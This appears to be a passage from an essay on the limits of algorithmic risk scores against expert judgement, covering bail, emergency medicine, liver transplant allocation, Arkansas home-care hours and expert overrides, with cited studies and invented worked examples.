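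The researchers then considered, for each group of patients, whether to admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctor decide. One policy automated 86% of decisions and left the rest, all in a single group, to doctors. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, and 53.6% of those who did not, compared with 77.0%. In 1,000 patients, of whom 420 will have a bad outcome, it would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but send home about 10 more patients who needed care. The researchers warn that this may be unacceptable, because 97.4% is below the 99% expected under guidelines.

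Doctors' judgement may also contribute little to the policy's performance. Across all 3,617 patients, admitting everyone with a score above 2, without consulting a doctor, would admit 97% of those with bad outcomes and 57% of the rest. The policy does only slightly better. It also came from a list of 2,187 possible policies that the researchers evaluated on the same 724 patients, so it may do less well on new ones.

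### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these methods require data on how each case turned out, but the decision itself often determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. For example, a court learns whether a defendant misses his hearing only if a judge releases him. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records, and judges release 800 of them and jail 200. Of those released, 120 (15%) miss court. If the judges chose at random, about 30 of the 200 jailed would have missed court too. If they jailed people who seemed unreliable in the courtroom, and were right, the number might be 120. The records look the same either way. Without further assumptions, we can say only that between 12% and 32% of the 1,000 would have missed court if everyone had been released. The swapping test can't help either, because whenever the judges treated two matched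 defendants differently, one of the outcomes is missing.

Statisticians often correct for missing outcomes by giving extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. This assumes that the judge saw nothing relevant beyond the record, which is the question being tested. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. The correction also assumes that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely reasonable, since people whom every judge would jail never appear among the known outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for judges seeing more than the record, but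 in that case derives only a range of possible answers.

Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses this to get around part of the problem that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. An algorithm can pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, so researchers can compare their crime rate with that of the strict judge's 80.

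In their simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42.0% fewer people without increasing crime. They concluded that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were useful information. But this comparison, like the one between the algorithm and the crude expert, is of accuracy. The judges could have useful private information and still do worse than the algorithm because they combine it badly with everything else. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests for such information more directly by measuring what judges add when they override an algorithm.

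Medicine has the same problem, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. Only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, and doctors decide which ones. Medical researchers have long called the resulting error "verification bias".

The emergency-room study is less exposed to this problem, because the researchers could see whether patients who went home came back. Also, a specialist rather than the emergency doctor usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. Alur and colleagues say this greatly reduces the problem, but it doesn't remove it. Suppose two patients with identical inputs each have an ulcer that a specialist would treat on seeing it. The emergency doctor admits one, whose treatment counts as a bad outcome. The other goes home, heals, and is counted as never having needed care. The doctor then gets credit in the test for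 telling them apart, when he may have chosen at random. Some of the 42 pairs could have arisen like this. Patients who returned to a hospital outside the system would also be counted as not having needed care.

A decision can also change the outcome. If a doctor senses that a patient is in danger and treatment saves him, a study that counts only deaths will record her correct judgement as a false alarm. The emergency-room study largely avoids this by counting urgent treatment itself as a bad outcome. Bail decisions are harder to test. A jailed defendant cannot miss a hearing, so the data do not show whether the judge was right to jail him.

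### What a positive result leaves open

The test can show that experts use something outside the inputs, but not what it is or whether anyone could record it. The emergency doctors may have asked about warfarin, which is easy to record, or noticed that a patient looked sicker than they would expect from her measurements, which is harder to record. They also knew each patient's age, which hospitals already record but the Glasgow-Blatchford Score does not use.

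A negative result is ambiguous too. The experts may know nothing beyond the data, or there may be too few cases to detect what they know. A doctor who admits everyone would also produce a negative result, however much she had noticed about her patients, because swapping her decisions between patients changes nothing when they are all the same.

If researchers suspect that experts are using a particular factor, they can record it and rerun the test, pairing only patients who also match on that factor. Alur and colleagues did this in simulations. When they paired cases on X alone, the test detected the expert's extra information in 94% of simulated datasets. When they paired on U as well, it did so in only 3%, about what chance would produce. A hospital could do the same with warfarin. If the doctors' advantage disappeared, warfarin would explain it, and the hospital could consider adding warfarin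 use to the score. If the advantage remained, the doctors would be using something else.

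## What happens to a factor that has no place in the data?

If the emergency doctors did better than the score because they asked about warfarin, a hospital that replaced them with the score would lose that information, and its usual checks might not reveal the loss. The formula would still assign a risk to a patient with an unrecorded factor, but it would be the average risk of everyone with the same recorded data.

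### Twenty patients on an unrecorded drug

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the same score. Twenty of them take a drug that raises their risk of a serious bleed to 30%, but the drug isn't in their records. The other 980 have a risk of 2%. On average, 6 of the 20 and 19.6 of the 980 will bleed, 25.6 in all, so a model trained on many such patients gives each of the 1,000 a risk of 2.56%.

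| | Drug not recorded | Drug recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for the 20 on the drug | 2.56% | 30% |
| Predicted risk for the other 980 | 2.56% | 2% |
| Calibrated? | Yes | Yes |
| Correct yes-or-no predictions | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Average squared error | 0.0249 | 0.0234 |

The model predicts about 26 bleeds and about 26 occur, so it is calibrated, but it underestimates the bleeding risk for the 20 patients on the drug nearly twelvefold.

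Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. If the model's output must be yes or no, it is most accurate when it predicts "no bleed" for everyone, which is right 97.4% of the time. Information about the drug would not change that prediction, since even a patient with a 30% risk will probably not bleed, but it could change the treatment. A doctor who takes precautions whenever the risk is above 5% would take them for these 20 patients if she knew about the drug, and for none of the 1,000 if she relied on the model.

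Adding data on the drug reduces the model's squared error by about 6%, but the hospital can only discover this by first recording who takes the drug. The omission may also become apparent when a second hospital uses the model. If 200 of every 1,000 patients with this score there take the drug, 76 of the 1,000 will bleed, but the model will still predict 26. The second hospital would see that the predictions were too low, but not why.

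### Home care in Arkansas

A form may lack a field for a factor for any of the five reasons. Arkansas pays helpers to bathe, dress and cook for low-income elderly and disabled people in their homes. Nurses in the state's Department of Human Services used to set each person's hours of help at their discretion, but in 2016 the department began to set them with an algorithm. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, the algorithm grouped people by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. Most could then get fewer than 40 hours a week, and only people who met special criteria, such as depending on a breathing machine, could get more.

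Under the earlier rules, younger disabled adults could receive up to 56 hours of care. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, used the programme to pay his parents for 56 hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. He and others sued the state. They alleged that the switch from nurses to the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours to 32.

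A nurse with discretion can allow for whatever she notices on a visit, such as a steep staircase or a father who can no longer lift his son, while the algorithm could use only the answers to its questions. This doesn't prove that the nurses had set the right hours. The 43% is the plaintiffs' own figure, and different nurses may have given different hours to people with the same needs. But when the state stopped asking nurses to set the hours, it lost the decisions a researcher would need to test whether the nurses knew something that the algorithm's questions missed.

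### Blanks that count as "no"

Sometimes a form has the right field but nobody fills it in. *Impact of Electronic Health Records on Information Practices in Mental Health Contexts* (Kariotis, Prictor and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies of how clinicians use such records. One found that clinicians may assume the opposite of what the record leaves out. If it doesn't mention that a patient has stopped following her treatment, for instance, they may assume that she is following it.

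Software can apply the same assumption to thousands of patients at once. If a model receives only diagnostic codes, and its makers treat a missing code as a "no", a depressed patient without the code for depression counts as not depressed. In another study that Kariotis and colleagues reviewed, relying on codes would have missed 110 of 119 mental health diagnoses, although the information needed to make them was elsewhere in the record. In the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 45 of 110 people diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder had no entry for it.

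A blank entry can be harder to spot than a missing field, because the makers of a model may see "depression" on their list of inputs and assume they have covered it. Blanks also aren't random, since some patients get their mental health care from a different service. Staff may also discuss a patient's personal circumstances without recording them, partly because they think such information is too subjective. A form that offered "yes", "no" and "not asked" would at least distinguish a negative answer from an unasked question.

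### A missed hearing without its cause

The Public Safety Assessment counts missed hearings but doesn't record why they were missed, so a man who was in hospital on the day scores the same as one who left town to avoid the hearing.

Suppose the first man has a chronic illness, and each man really has a 30% chance of missing his next hearing. A score of 30% for both is accurate, and adding the reason would not improve it. But a court could help the first man by moving the hearing or letting him attend by video, and neither change would do much to make the second man more likely to attend. The reason for an absence can therefore affect what the judge should do even when it doesn't change the prediction.

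The outcome the formula predicts is missing the same information as the input. If the first man misses another hearing because he is back in hospital, and the court issues a warrant before learning why, the data will show that he failed to appear. Even if the judge hears the explanation, researchers who later update the formula from the same records will see only two missed hearings.

### Cost in place of need

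A formula can also have suitable inputs and still predict the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one that is typical of the industry and affects millions of people in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness.

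This happened because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which its designers used as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost is attractive because it summarises many health needs in one number, appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning. But cost also depends on access to care. Black patients had less access, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

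Two women may have equally severe diabetes but receive very different amounts of care. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and hers costs $5,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second woman well below the first, so she may miss out on extra help because she has had so little care. Adding more inputs would not solve this and might make it worse, because a more accurate model of cost would better predict who goes without care.

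Checking the predictions against actual costs would not have exposed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they also had data on illness to compare with the scores. They calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Five years after a liver transplant

A target can also leave out what happens later. Until 2018, UK transplant centres had the first offer of local donor livers and gave each one to their sickest suitable patient. The scheme described in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* instead offers each liver to the patient anywhere in the country who is likely to benefit most.

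NHS Blood and Transplant calculates the benefit from 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. It estimates the patient's chance of still being alive at each point in the next five years, both with this liver and without it, and measures the area between the two curves:

benefit = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(*t*) − S₀(*t*)] d*t*

Here S₁(*t*) is the chance of being alive after *t* years with the transplant, and S₀(*t*) is the chance without it. The result is the average number of extra years the patient would live within the five-year period, so no patient can gain more than five. The figures below are invented.

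| Average years of life | Patient aged 28 | Patient aged 64 |
|---|---|---|
| In the next five years, without the transplant | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| In the next five years, with it | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| **Gain within five years** | **0.5** | **2.3** |
| In total, without the transplant | 8 | 3 |
| In total, with it | 35 | 14 |
| **Total gain** | **27** | **11** |

The score favours the older patient, though the younger one would gain far more over a lifetime. It includes age as one of the 21 facts about the patient, but leaves out any years gained after the fifth.

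Younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, according to the website agediscrimination.info. The five-year limit may not be the only cause. Older patients may also be in more immediate danger, which is a reason to favour them. In the example, the 64-year-old may die before another liver arrives, while the 28-year-old can probably wait for one. After the new scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, but short-term deaths on the waiting list also fell, and death rates became similar across age groups.

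In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated three ways of allocating livers: by patients' expected survival without a transplant, by their expected survival after one, and by the difference between the two. Such a simulation can estimate who would live longer under each rule, but it can't determine whether an extra year for a patient who is close to death should count for more than a year in a young patient's distant future.

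Some patients object to a different omission. PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* says that people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts, wait longer than others and that the score does not adequately reflect the burden they live with. A measure of survival can't count years of severe itching, for example, unless the itching also predicts death.

### What a form does to the notes

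Forms also influence what professionals write down. *Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department*, a systematic review, includes a 1989 Canadian study that compared 100 patients' charts on a new template with 100 ordinary paper charts. The template listed 32 items for patients with injuries to the brain or nervous system. Doctors who used it recorded the time of the incident and the patient's medical history more often, but treatment plans less often.

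Structured forms can improve records. *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality* found that the quality of outpatient notes rose by 20% after several centres introduced the forms. Eight of the 11 rated elements improved significantly, probably because a field reminds a doctor to fill it in. But a rating based on 11 expected elements may not detect the loss of other information.

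Free text has its own faults. *Exploring Physicians' Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* reports that many doctors still preferred it to the structured fields of their new system because it was flexible and quick. But one recalled that under the old system, medications were mostly copied from one note to the next in the hope that they were correct.

The clearest losses are in mental health care, where much of the relevant information takes the form of a story. Kariotis and colleagues report that templates often restrict these stories and that some of what clinicians learn does not fit the fields. In one study, information about drug and alcohol problems was more likely to be in the free-text notes, even though the record had structured forms for it. A model given only the structured fields would have missed much of that information.

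Tentative ideas can disappear too. On paper, clinicians could jot down an idea and develop it before making a judgement, but an entry in an electronic record felt final. A clinician who suspects that a patient is hiding something might therefore wait until she is sure before recording it, and end up never recording it.

Nurses have noticed a similar change. Many wards used to keep a Kardex, a paper file summarizing each patient's care. Of the 18 participants in *Uncovering the Value of a Historical Paper-Based Collaborative Artifact*, nine said they lost support for writing narrative notes when the Kardex was removed. A small group recalling an older system is weak evidence of how much information was lost, but their accounts fit what the mental health studies found.

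A form can even change the conversation. *Delivering person-centered care with an electronic health record* describes how open questions can become closed ones when a clinician works through drop-down boxes. Suppose a clinician would normally ask a patient what has been worrying her, but the form asks her to choose between money, housing, health and family. She is afraid of her son, so she says "family", and the clinician moves on. He now knows only what is in the record, so he has nothing extra with which to correct the formula. If he had asked the open question, he would know about her son even if he had recorded only "family".

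Removing the form doesn't guarantee a fuller record. *Ambient scribe in general practice* tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Notes made with the software contained more of the signs doctors observed and more of their plans than notes from before its introduction, but fewer symptoms and measurements.

### Leaving something out on purpose

A formula's makers may have good reasons to omit a factor. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, relies on official records, so a defendant can't improve his score by lying convincingly. A legislature might ban the use of race in bail decisions, even if including race made predictions more accurate, because legislators consider it unjust to jail someone partly for his race.

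The liver score is a documented example. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind it in October 2022, being in hospital was one of the statistically significant factors. In May 2023, after a committee had discussed it, the organisation set that factor's effect to zero. One good argument for doing so, which may or may not have been the committee's, is that hospitals decide whom to admit, so a transplant centre could change a patient's score by admitting them.

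The organisation declared this exclusion by naming the factor and publishing its decision to leave it out. An exclusion is silent if people who use or are subject to the formula have no way of knowing about it. Ideally, whoever declares an exclusion also gives the reason and keeps recording the factor, so that others can work out how much worse the formula performs without it. Suppose the hospital in the first example leaves out the drug because patients often misreport what they take. It can identify the 20 patients who said they took the drug, and check what happened to them, only if it still records their answers. If it does, it will find about 6 bleeds where the model predicted 0.5, and may decide that an unreliable answer is better than none.

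Keeping a record of race is especially important. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients with the same score only because the records included each patient's race. If the health system had deleted race from its records to prevent discrimination, the algorithm would still have predicted cost, and the bias would have been much harder to find.

The official definition of the liver score includes the five-year limit but doesn't make its consequences obvious. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the difference between two estimates of five-year survival, and a patient could read that without realising what it means for someone aged 28. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of charities asked for the calculation to be peer reviewed and shared in a way that patients and the public could understand. According to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*,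 the committee reviewing the scheme had finished its work by December 2025 and was handing over to those who would carry out the changes.

The Arkansas courts considered whether the state had disclosed enough about its algorithm. The Arkansas Department of Human Services had published a notice before adopting it, but in May 2018 a judge ruled that the notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours of care until it had adopted the rule properly. The department then passed an emergency rule, and the state's Supreme Court held by five votes to two that this allowed it to continue, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. The dispute over notice did not settle whether the hours were adequate. The conflict continued after the state moved to a simpler system, which classed 30% of people on the programme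 as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocates who had opposed the first system.

Professionals also leave things out deliberately. Kariotis and colleagues found that mental health clinicians sometimes tone down sensitive information or keep it in a separate record. This may protect a patient from stigma, since other health professionals sometimes treat people worse because of a psychiatric diagnosis. But a model given only the main record will make predictions as if the patient didn't have the problem, and the people who use those predictions won't know that anything is missing. The clinician could mark the entry as "withheld", but in a mental health record that word alone might reveal what she was trying to keep private.

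## When experts can override a score, do they restore what it left out?

A score can omit a fact without harm if the person using the score notices the fact and overrides the recommendation. Courts and hospitals mostly deal with omissions this way, and overrides are common. In New York City, an official assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), judges followed the assessment's recommendations in about half of the nonviolent cases and less than a third of the violent ones. In the remaining cases, judges may have known something about the defendant that the assessment missed, or they may simply have wanted to release fewer people.

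### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova and colleagues found a way to tell these explanations apart in a 2025 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The detailed figures here come from their 2023 working paper. They used 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm there adds up points for factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommends jail only for people with the highest score for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges also receive a report with facts the algorithm ignores, such as whether the defendant is homeless and the pretrial officer's concerns. They usually decide from this report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to jail.

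Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those released miss a hearing or are arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. To compare her with the algorithm at the same release rate, they estimate how many of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct if released. If she overrides the algorithm only because she is stricter or more lenient, she still releases the people with the lowest scores, so the two numbers match. If the estimate is only 11, her disagreements with the algorithm's ranking made her decisions worse.

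The judge jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released (the selective labels problem). But the city assigned cases almost at random among the judges working at a given time, so the judges saw similar defendants. For defendants with scores below a given cut-off, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the trend line to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everyone below the cut-off. Many judges already released nearly all of these defendants, so the line needed only a short extension.

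On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

These judges did worse than an algorithm that was itself a weak predictor. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the city released everyone, compared with 13.8% of those the algorithm recommends releasing. That implies a rate of only about one in five among those it would jail. Among the people the judges actually released, the rate was 15.9%. If these estimates are right, the people the judges jailed were on average less likely to commit misconduct if released than the people they let out.

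The share of judges who beat the algorithm is uncertain. The margin of error runs from almost 0% to about 22%, and the estimate falls to 5% if a machine-learning model replaces the city's points system. Still, the differences between judges were not just luck, because how well a judge did in the first half of their cases predicted how well they did in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They ran these checks because the judges might have had other goals, such as preventing violence rather than missed hearings. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but some may not obey it. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar,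 Engberg and colleagues (2024) also conclude that courts could release more people with no effect on public safety if judges who seldom follow recommendations did so more often.

### What the better judges knew

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to look for the source of the difference. Because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, they put only those very likely to be worse than the algorithm in the weaker group. Some judges in the stronger group may therefore also be worse than the algorithm.

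| | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate compared with the algorithm's | 1.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
| Change in release rate after an unrelated violent case | No clear change | 5.6 points lower |
| Use of money bail, for defendants with the same score | Less frequent | 9.9 points more frequent |
| Use of supervision as a condition of release | 12.8 points more frequent | Less frequent |

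Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, much as Goldberg fitted equations to his psychologists' judgements. The two models performed almost identically. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's psychologists generally had, but the stronger judges did better than theirs. This is good evidence that some judges have useful information the algorithm lacks and that others only add noise.

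The weaker judges considered facts outside the algorithm, but often the wrong ones. They were especially reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though these facts were of little use for predicting misconduct. They gave less weight than the stronger judges to the pretrial officer's warnings, which were useful for predicting it. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. The effect had disappeared by the fourth shift. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants, with no clear change for white defendants.

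The source of the stronger judges' advantage is less clear. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones said they gave more weight than the others to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less to demographic facts, especially race. But the model of the stronger judges reproduced almost none of their 1.5-point advantage, even when the researchers gave it the facts they had coded from the pretrial reports. The judges may have responded to details in the reports that the coding missed, or combined the facts in ways that the model did not learn.

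The stronger judges may also have changed the outcomes, because they more often required supervision, drug treatment or no contact with the victim. Suppose two judges each release a man with a drug problem, and only one judge orders treatment. If treatment keeps him out of trouble, the misconduct rate among the defendants she releases falls, even though she predicted his risk no better than her colleague would have. Her knowledge of his drug problem would still be valuable, but for choosing his release conditions rather than for estimating his risk.

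Experience, a law degree and political party did not clearly predict which judges were stronger, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. A court therefore could not easily reserve the power to override for the judges who use it well, unless it first measured how each judge's decisions turned out.

### Overrides that are not about information

A judge may also depart from a score to avoid blame, since everyone can see her mistake if she releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it if she jails someone who would have behaved. A change in Kentucky's law in June 2011 made it possible to see how much avoiding blame matters.

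Kentucky's judges already received a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the points behind these levels. A man with a pending case (7 points), an earlier missed hearing (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, which was moderate. One earlier felony conviction would have added a point and made him high risk. The new law kept the same scoring but recommended that judges set no money bail for people at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk.

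Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, finds that the recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to set no money bail in cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. She compared defendants on either side of that line, before and after the law. Another provision, which required judges to consider the risk level, could explain part of the change, but she estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases, and her result allows for the rest. The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so it should have made little difference if they had been setting bail for lower-risk defendants only because they knew something the score left out.

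The effect also appeared for people on misdemeanour charges with no risk factors, whom judges almost certainly already knew to be low risk. Albright argues that this happens because a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to whoever wrote it. The findings in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* fit this account. Judges facing re-election followed recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

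Waiving money bail may not reduce the number of people in jail, since some defendants would have paid and been released anyway. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the scores.

Doctors can depart from an algorithm because they distrust it, even when they have no information that it lacks. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the chance of a bacterial infection from the symptoms, then revised the estimate after seeing a result from either a dipstick (the usual urine test) or an AI tool. The two were equally accurate, and the physicians knew how accurate, but those who saw the AI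 result revised their estimates 41% less. About a third of them largely ignored it. Extra knowledge of the patients cannot explain the gap, because the patients were imaginary and every physician had the same facts about them.

The physicians also gave too little weight to negative results from the AI tool. A dipstick that detects white blood cells is positive in about 81% of infected patients and negative in about 58% of uninfected patients. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises the chance to 66% and a negative result lowers it to 25%, so the negative result is more informative. Physicians took this into account when the result came from a dipstick but not when it came from the AI tool, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick.

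In another part of the experiment, the AI tool had already used the dipstick result. Physicians who knew this and then saw the result separately still revised their estimates almost as much as if it were new evidence. An expert can make the same mistake with any score. A judge who sees a high risk score and then raises her estimate of the risk because of the defendant's long criminal record may believe she is correcting an omission, even though the record is the main reason the score is high.

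These cases were hypothetical, and physicians might use a real tool differently. Evidence from actual treatment is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat were not justified by how much patients stood to benefit, and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew when a guideline did not apply.

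### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole officers in Georgia use a score from 1 to 10 to decide how closely to supervise each person leaving prison. The recommended level is standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8 and specialised for 9 or 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. (Powell worked for the state department that supervises these people.) Officers chose closer supervision than recommended in 15% of cases and lighter supervision in 11%.

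| | People | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Officer followed the score | 6,157 | 62% |
| Officer chose closer supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Officer chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

Assamidanov and Powell use the random assignment of officers to parolees to separate the effect of an override from differences in who received one. They conclude that supervising parolees more closely than the algorithm recommended reduced new arrests, and that supervising them less closely had no significant effect. In their view, this suggests that officers sometimes notice things the algorithm misses.

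Closer supervision might reduce arrests for anyone, though, so crediting the officers' judgement would require evidence that the people they chose benefited more than similar people chosen at random. The records also suggest that some officers were counting the same information twice. People whom officers moved to closer supervision had an average of 1.32 earlier arrests for violence, against 0.92 for those whose officers followed the score, and the algorithm already included those arrests. The lighter overrides are more encouraging. If they did no harm, the officers saved the department's time, but the study may have missed a harm.

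### Giving exceptions a formal route

An institution can do more than allow overrides. It can specify who may make an exception, on what grounds and by how much.

The American system for allocating donor livers does this with exception points. It ranks most adults by a score called MELD, which runs from 6 to 40 and uses mainly blood tests to estimate how soon a patient will die without a transplant. The score works badly for some patients with liver cancer, whose blood tests may be nearly normal while the tumour grows towards the point where a transplant can no longer help. Patients whose tumours meet set limits on size and number can therefore receive a higher score, usually after a six-month wait. For less standard conditions, the hospital applies to a national board of transplant specialists. The board can consider, for example, repeated serious infections in someone with primary sclerosing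 cholangitis, the bile duct disease whose patients feel that the British score does not account for them.

Unlike a judge's override, an exception of this kind goes back into the formula as a number, so the patient still competes with everyone else on one list. The size of that number therefore matters. When the system began in 2002, it gave cancer patients so many points that they received livers much faster than others, and its managers reduced the points several times. Since 2019 they have tied most exception scores to the typical score of recent transplant recipients in the area. They could make these corrections because they knew how many points each exception was worth and what happened to the patients. Because hospitals have a reason to seek points for every patient they can, a board with no stake in the case decides whether to grant them.

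Under a looser arrangement, American federal judges can sentence outside the guideline range, but they must give their specific reasons in court and in writing. The United States Sentencing Commission collects these reasons. If hundreds of judges reduce sentences for the same reason, the Commission can see that the guidelines may be missing something and amend them. The guidelines also listed many approved grounds for departure until November 2025, when the Commission deleted most of them. Judges now rely on the broader factors in the sentencing statute.

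A written reason makes an exception easier to challenge, but it limits the size of the exception much less than a points system does. The reason a judge gives may also not be the real one. The weaker judges in Angelova's study probably would not have written that they jailed a defendant because of somebody else's crime two days earlier, and they may not have known that this was why.

Psychologists who assess the risk of violence often use a third design, structured professional judgement. In the best-known version, the HCR-20, the assessor rates twenty items covering the person's history, present mental state and future circumstances. The list ensures that she looks for the important facts, but she does not have to add up the ratings. She decides for herself whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high, so a single unusual fact, such as a specific threat, can justify "high" for someone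 with few other risk factors.

Giving experts more discretion seems to make predictions somewhat less accurate, at least for sexual offenders. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2009) combined 118 studies. Its results imply that, given one man who reoffended and one who did not, a formula designed for the purpose rates the reoffender as the higher risk about 68% of the time. Structured judgement does so about 63% of the time and unaided judgement about 62%, although few studies had tested structured judgement. In the few studies where assessors could adjust a formula's result, their adjustments made it less accurate.

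The two approaches seem closer in accuracy when predicting violence in general. *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction* (Yang, Wong and Coid, 2010) found that nine instruments of both kinds predicted about equally well. But researchers often test the HCR-20 by adding up its items, which turns it into a formula. A good result then supports the list of items but provides little evidence about the assessor's final rating.

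### When is it worth being able to explain?

The person being assessed may also know something important, for example that he was in hospital on the day he missed a hearing. Unlike a fixed algorithm, a human expert can listen to this. Iakovlev and Liang (2024) use a mathematical model in *The Value of Context* to work out how much that advantage is worth.

In their model, a person's true condition depends on a long list of yes-or-no facts. Every evaluator sees some standard ones. The algorithm also sees a large, fixed share of the rest, while a human sees a smaller share that can differ from person to person. They assume, in the human evaluator's favour, that the conversation always brings out whichever facts help the person most. The value of context is the improvement this brings over an evaluator who sees only the standard facts.

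Iakovlev and Liang prove that the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows, provided that the person has no idea beforehand which of the non-standard facts matter or in which direction. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no facts, and each of the roughly one million possible combinations leads to a good or bad outcome as if by the toss of a coin. A patient tells the doctor any two facts about himself. More than 262,000 combinations are still possible, and almost exactly half of those lead to a good outcome, so the doctor's estimate barely moves from 50%, almost regardless of which two facts the patient picks. An algorithm given 18 of the 20 facts has only four combinations left, so its estimate may be far from 50%.

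Someone who wants an accurate assessment should then prefer the algorithm. If the human sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%, 14 facts are enough for this result, provided that person's preferences meet some mild conditions. But someone who would lose more from a bad assessment than gain from a good one may prefer the human, because the human learns less.

The result can fail when only a few facts matter and the person can tell the evaluator all of them, or when he knows in advance what a particular fact means. Both conditions hold for the person with a broken leg, the bleeding patient who knows that warfarin makes bleeding worse, and the defendant with a hospital letter. A conversation can help these people a great deal, but it does much less for someone who feels that his life is too unusual for any formula and cannot say which part of it should change the prediction.

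In the model, both evaluators draw the correct conclusion from what they see. Most of the bail judges did not, so the right to explain may be worth less in practice than in the model. But the model measures only the effect on the evaluation, and a court that sees a hospital letter may also move the next hearing.

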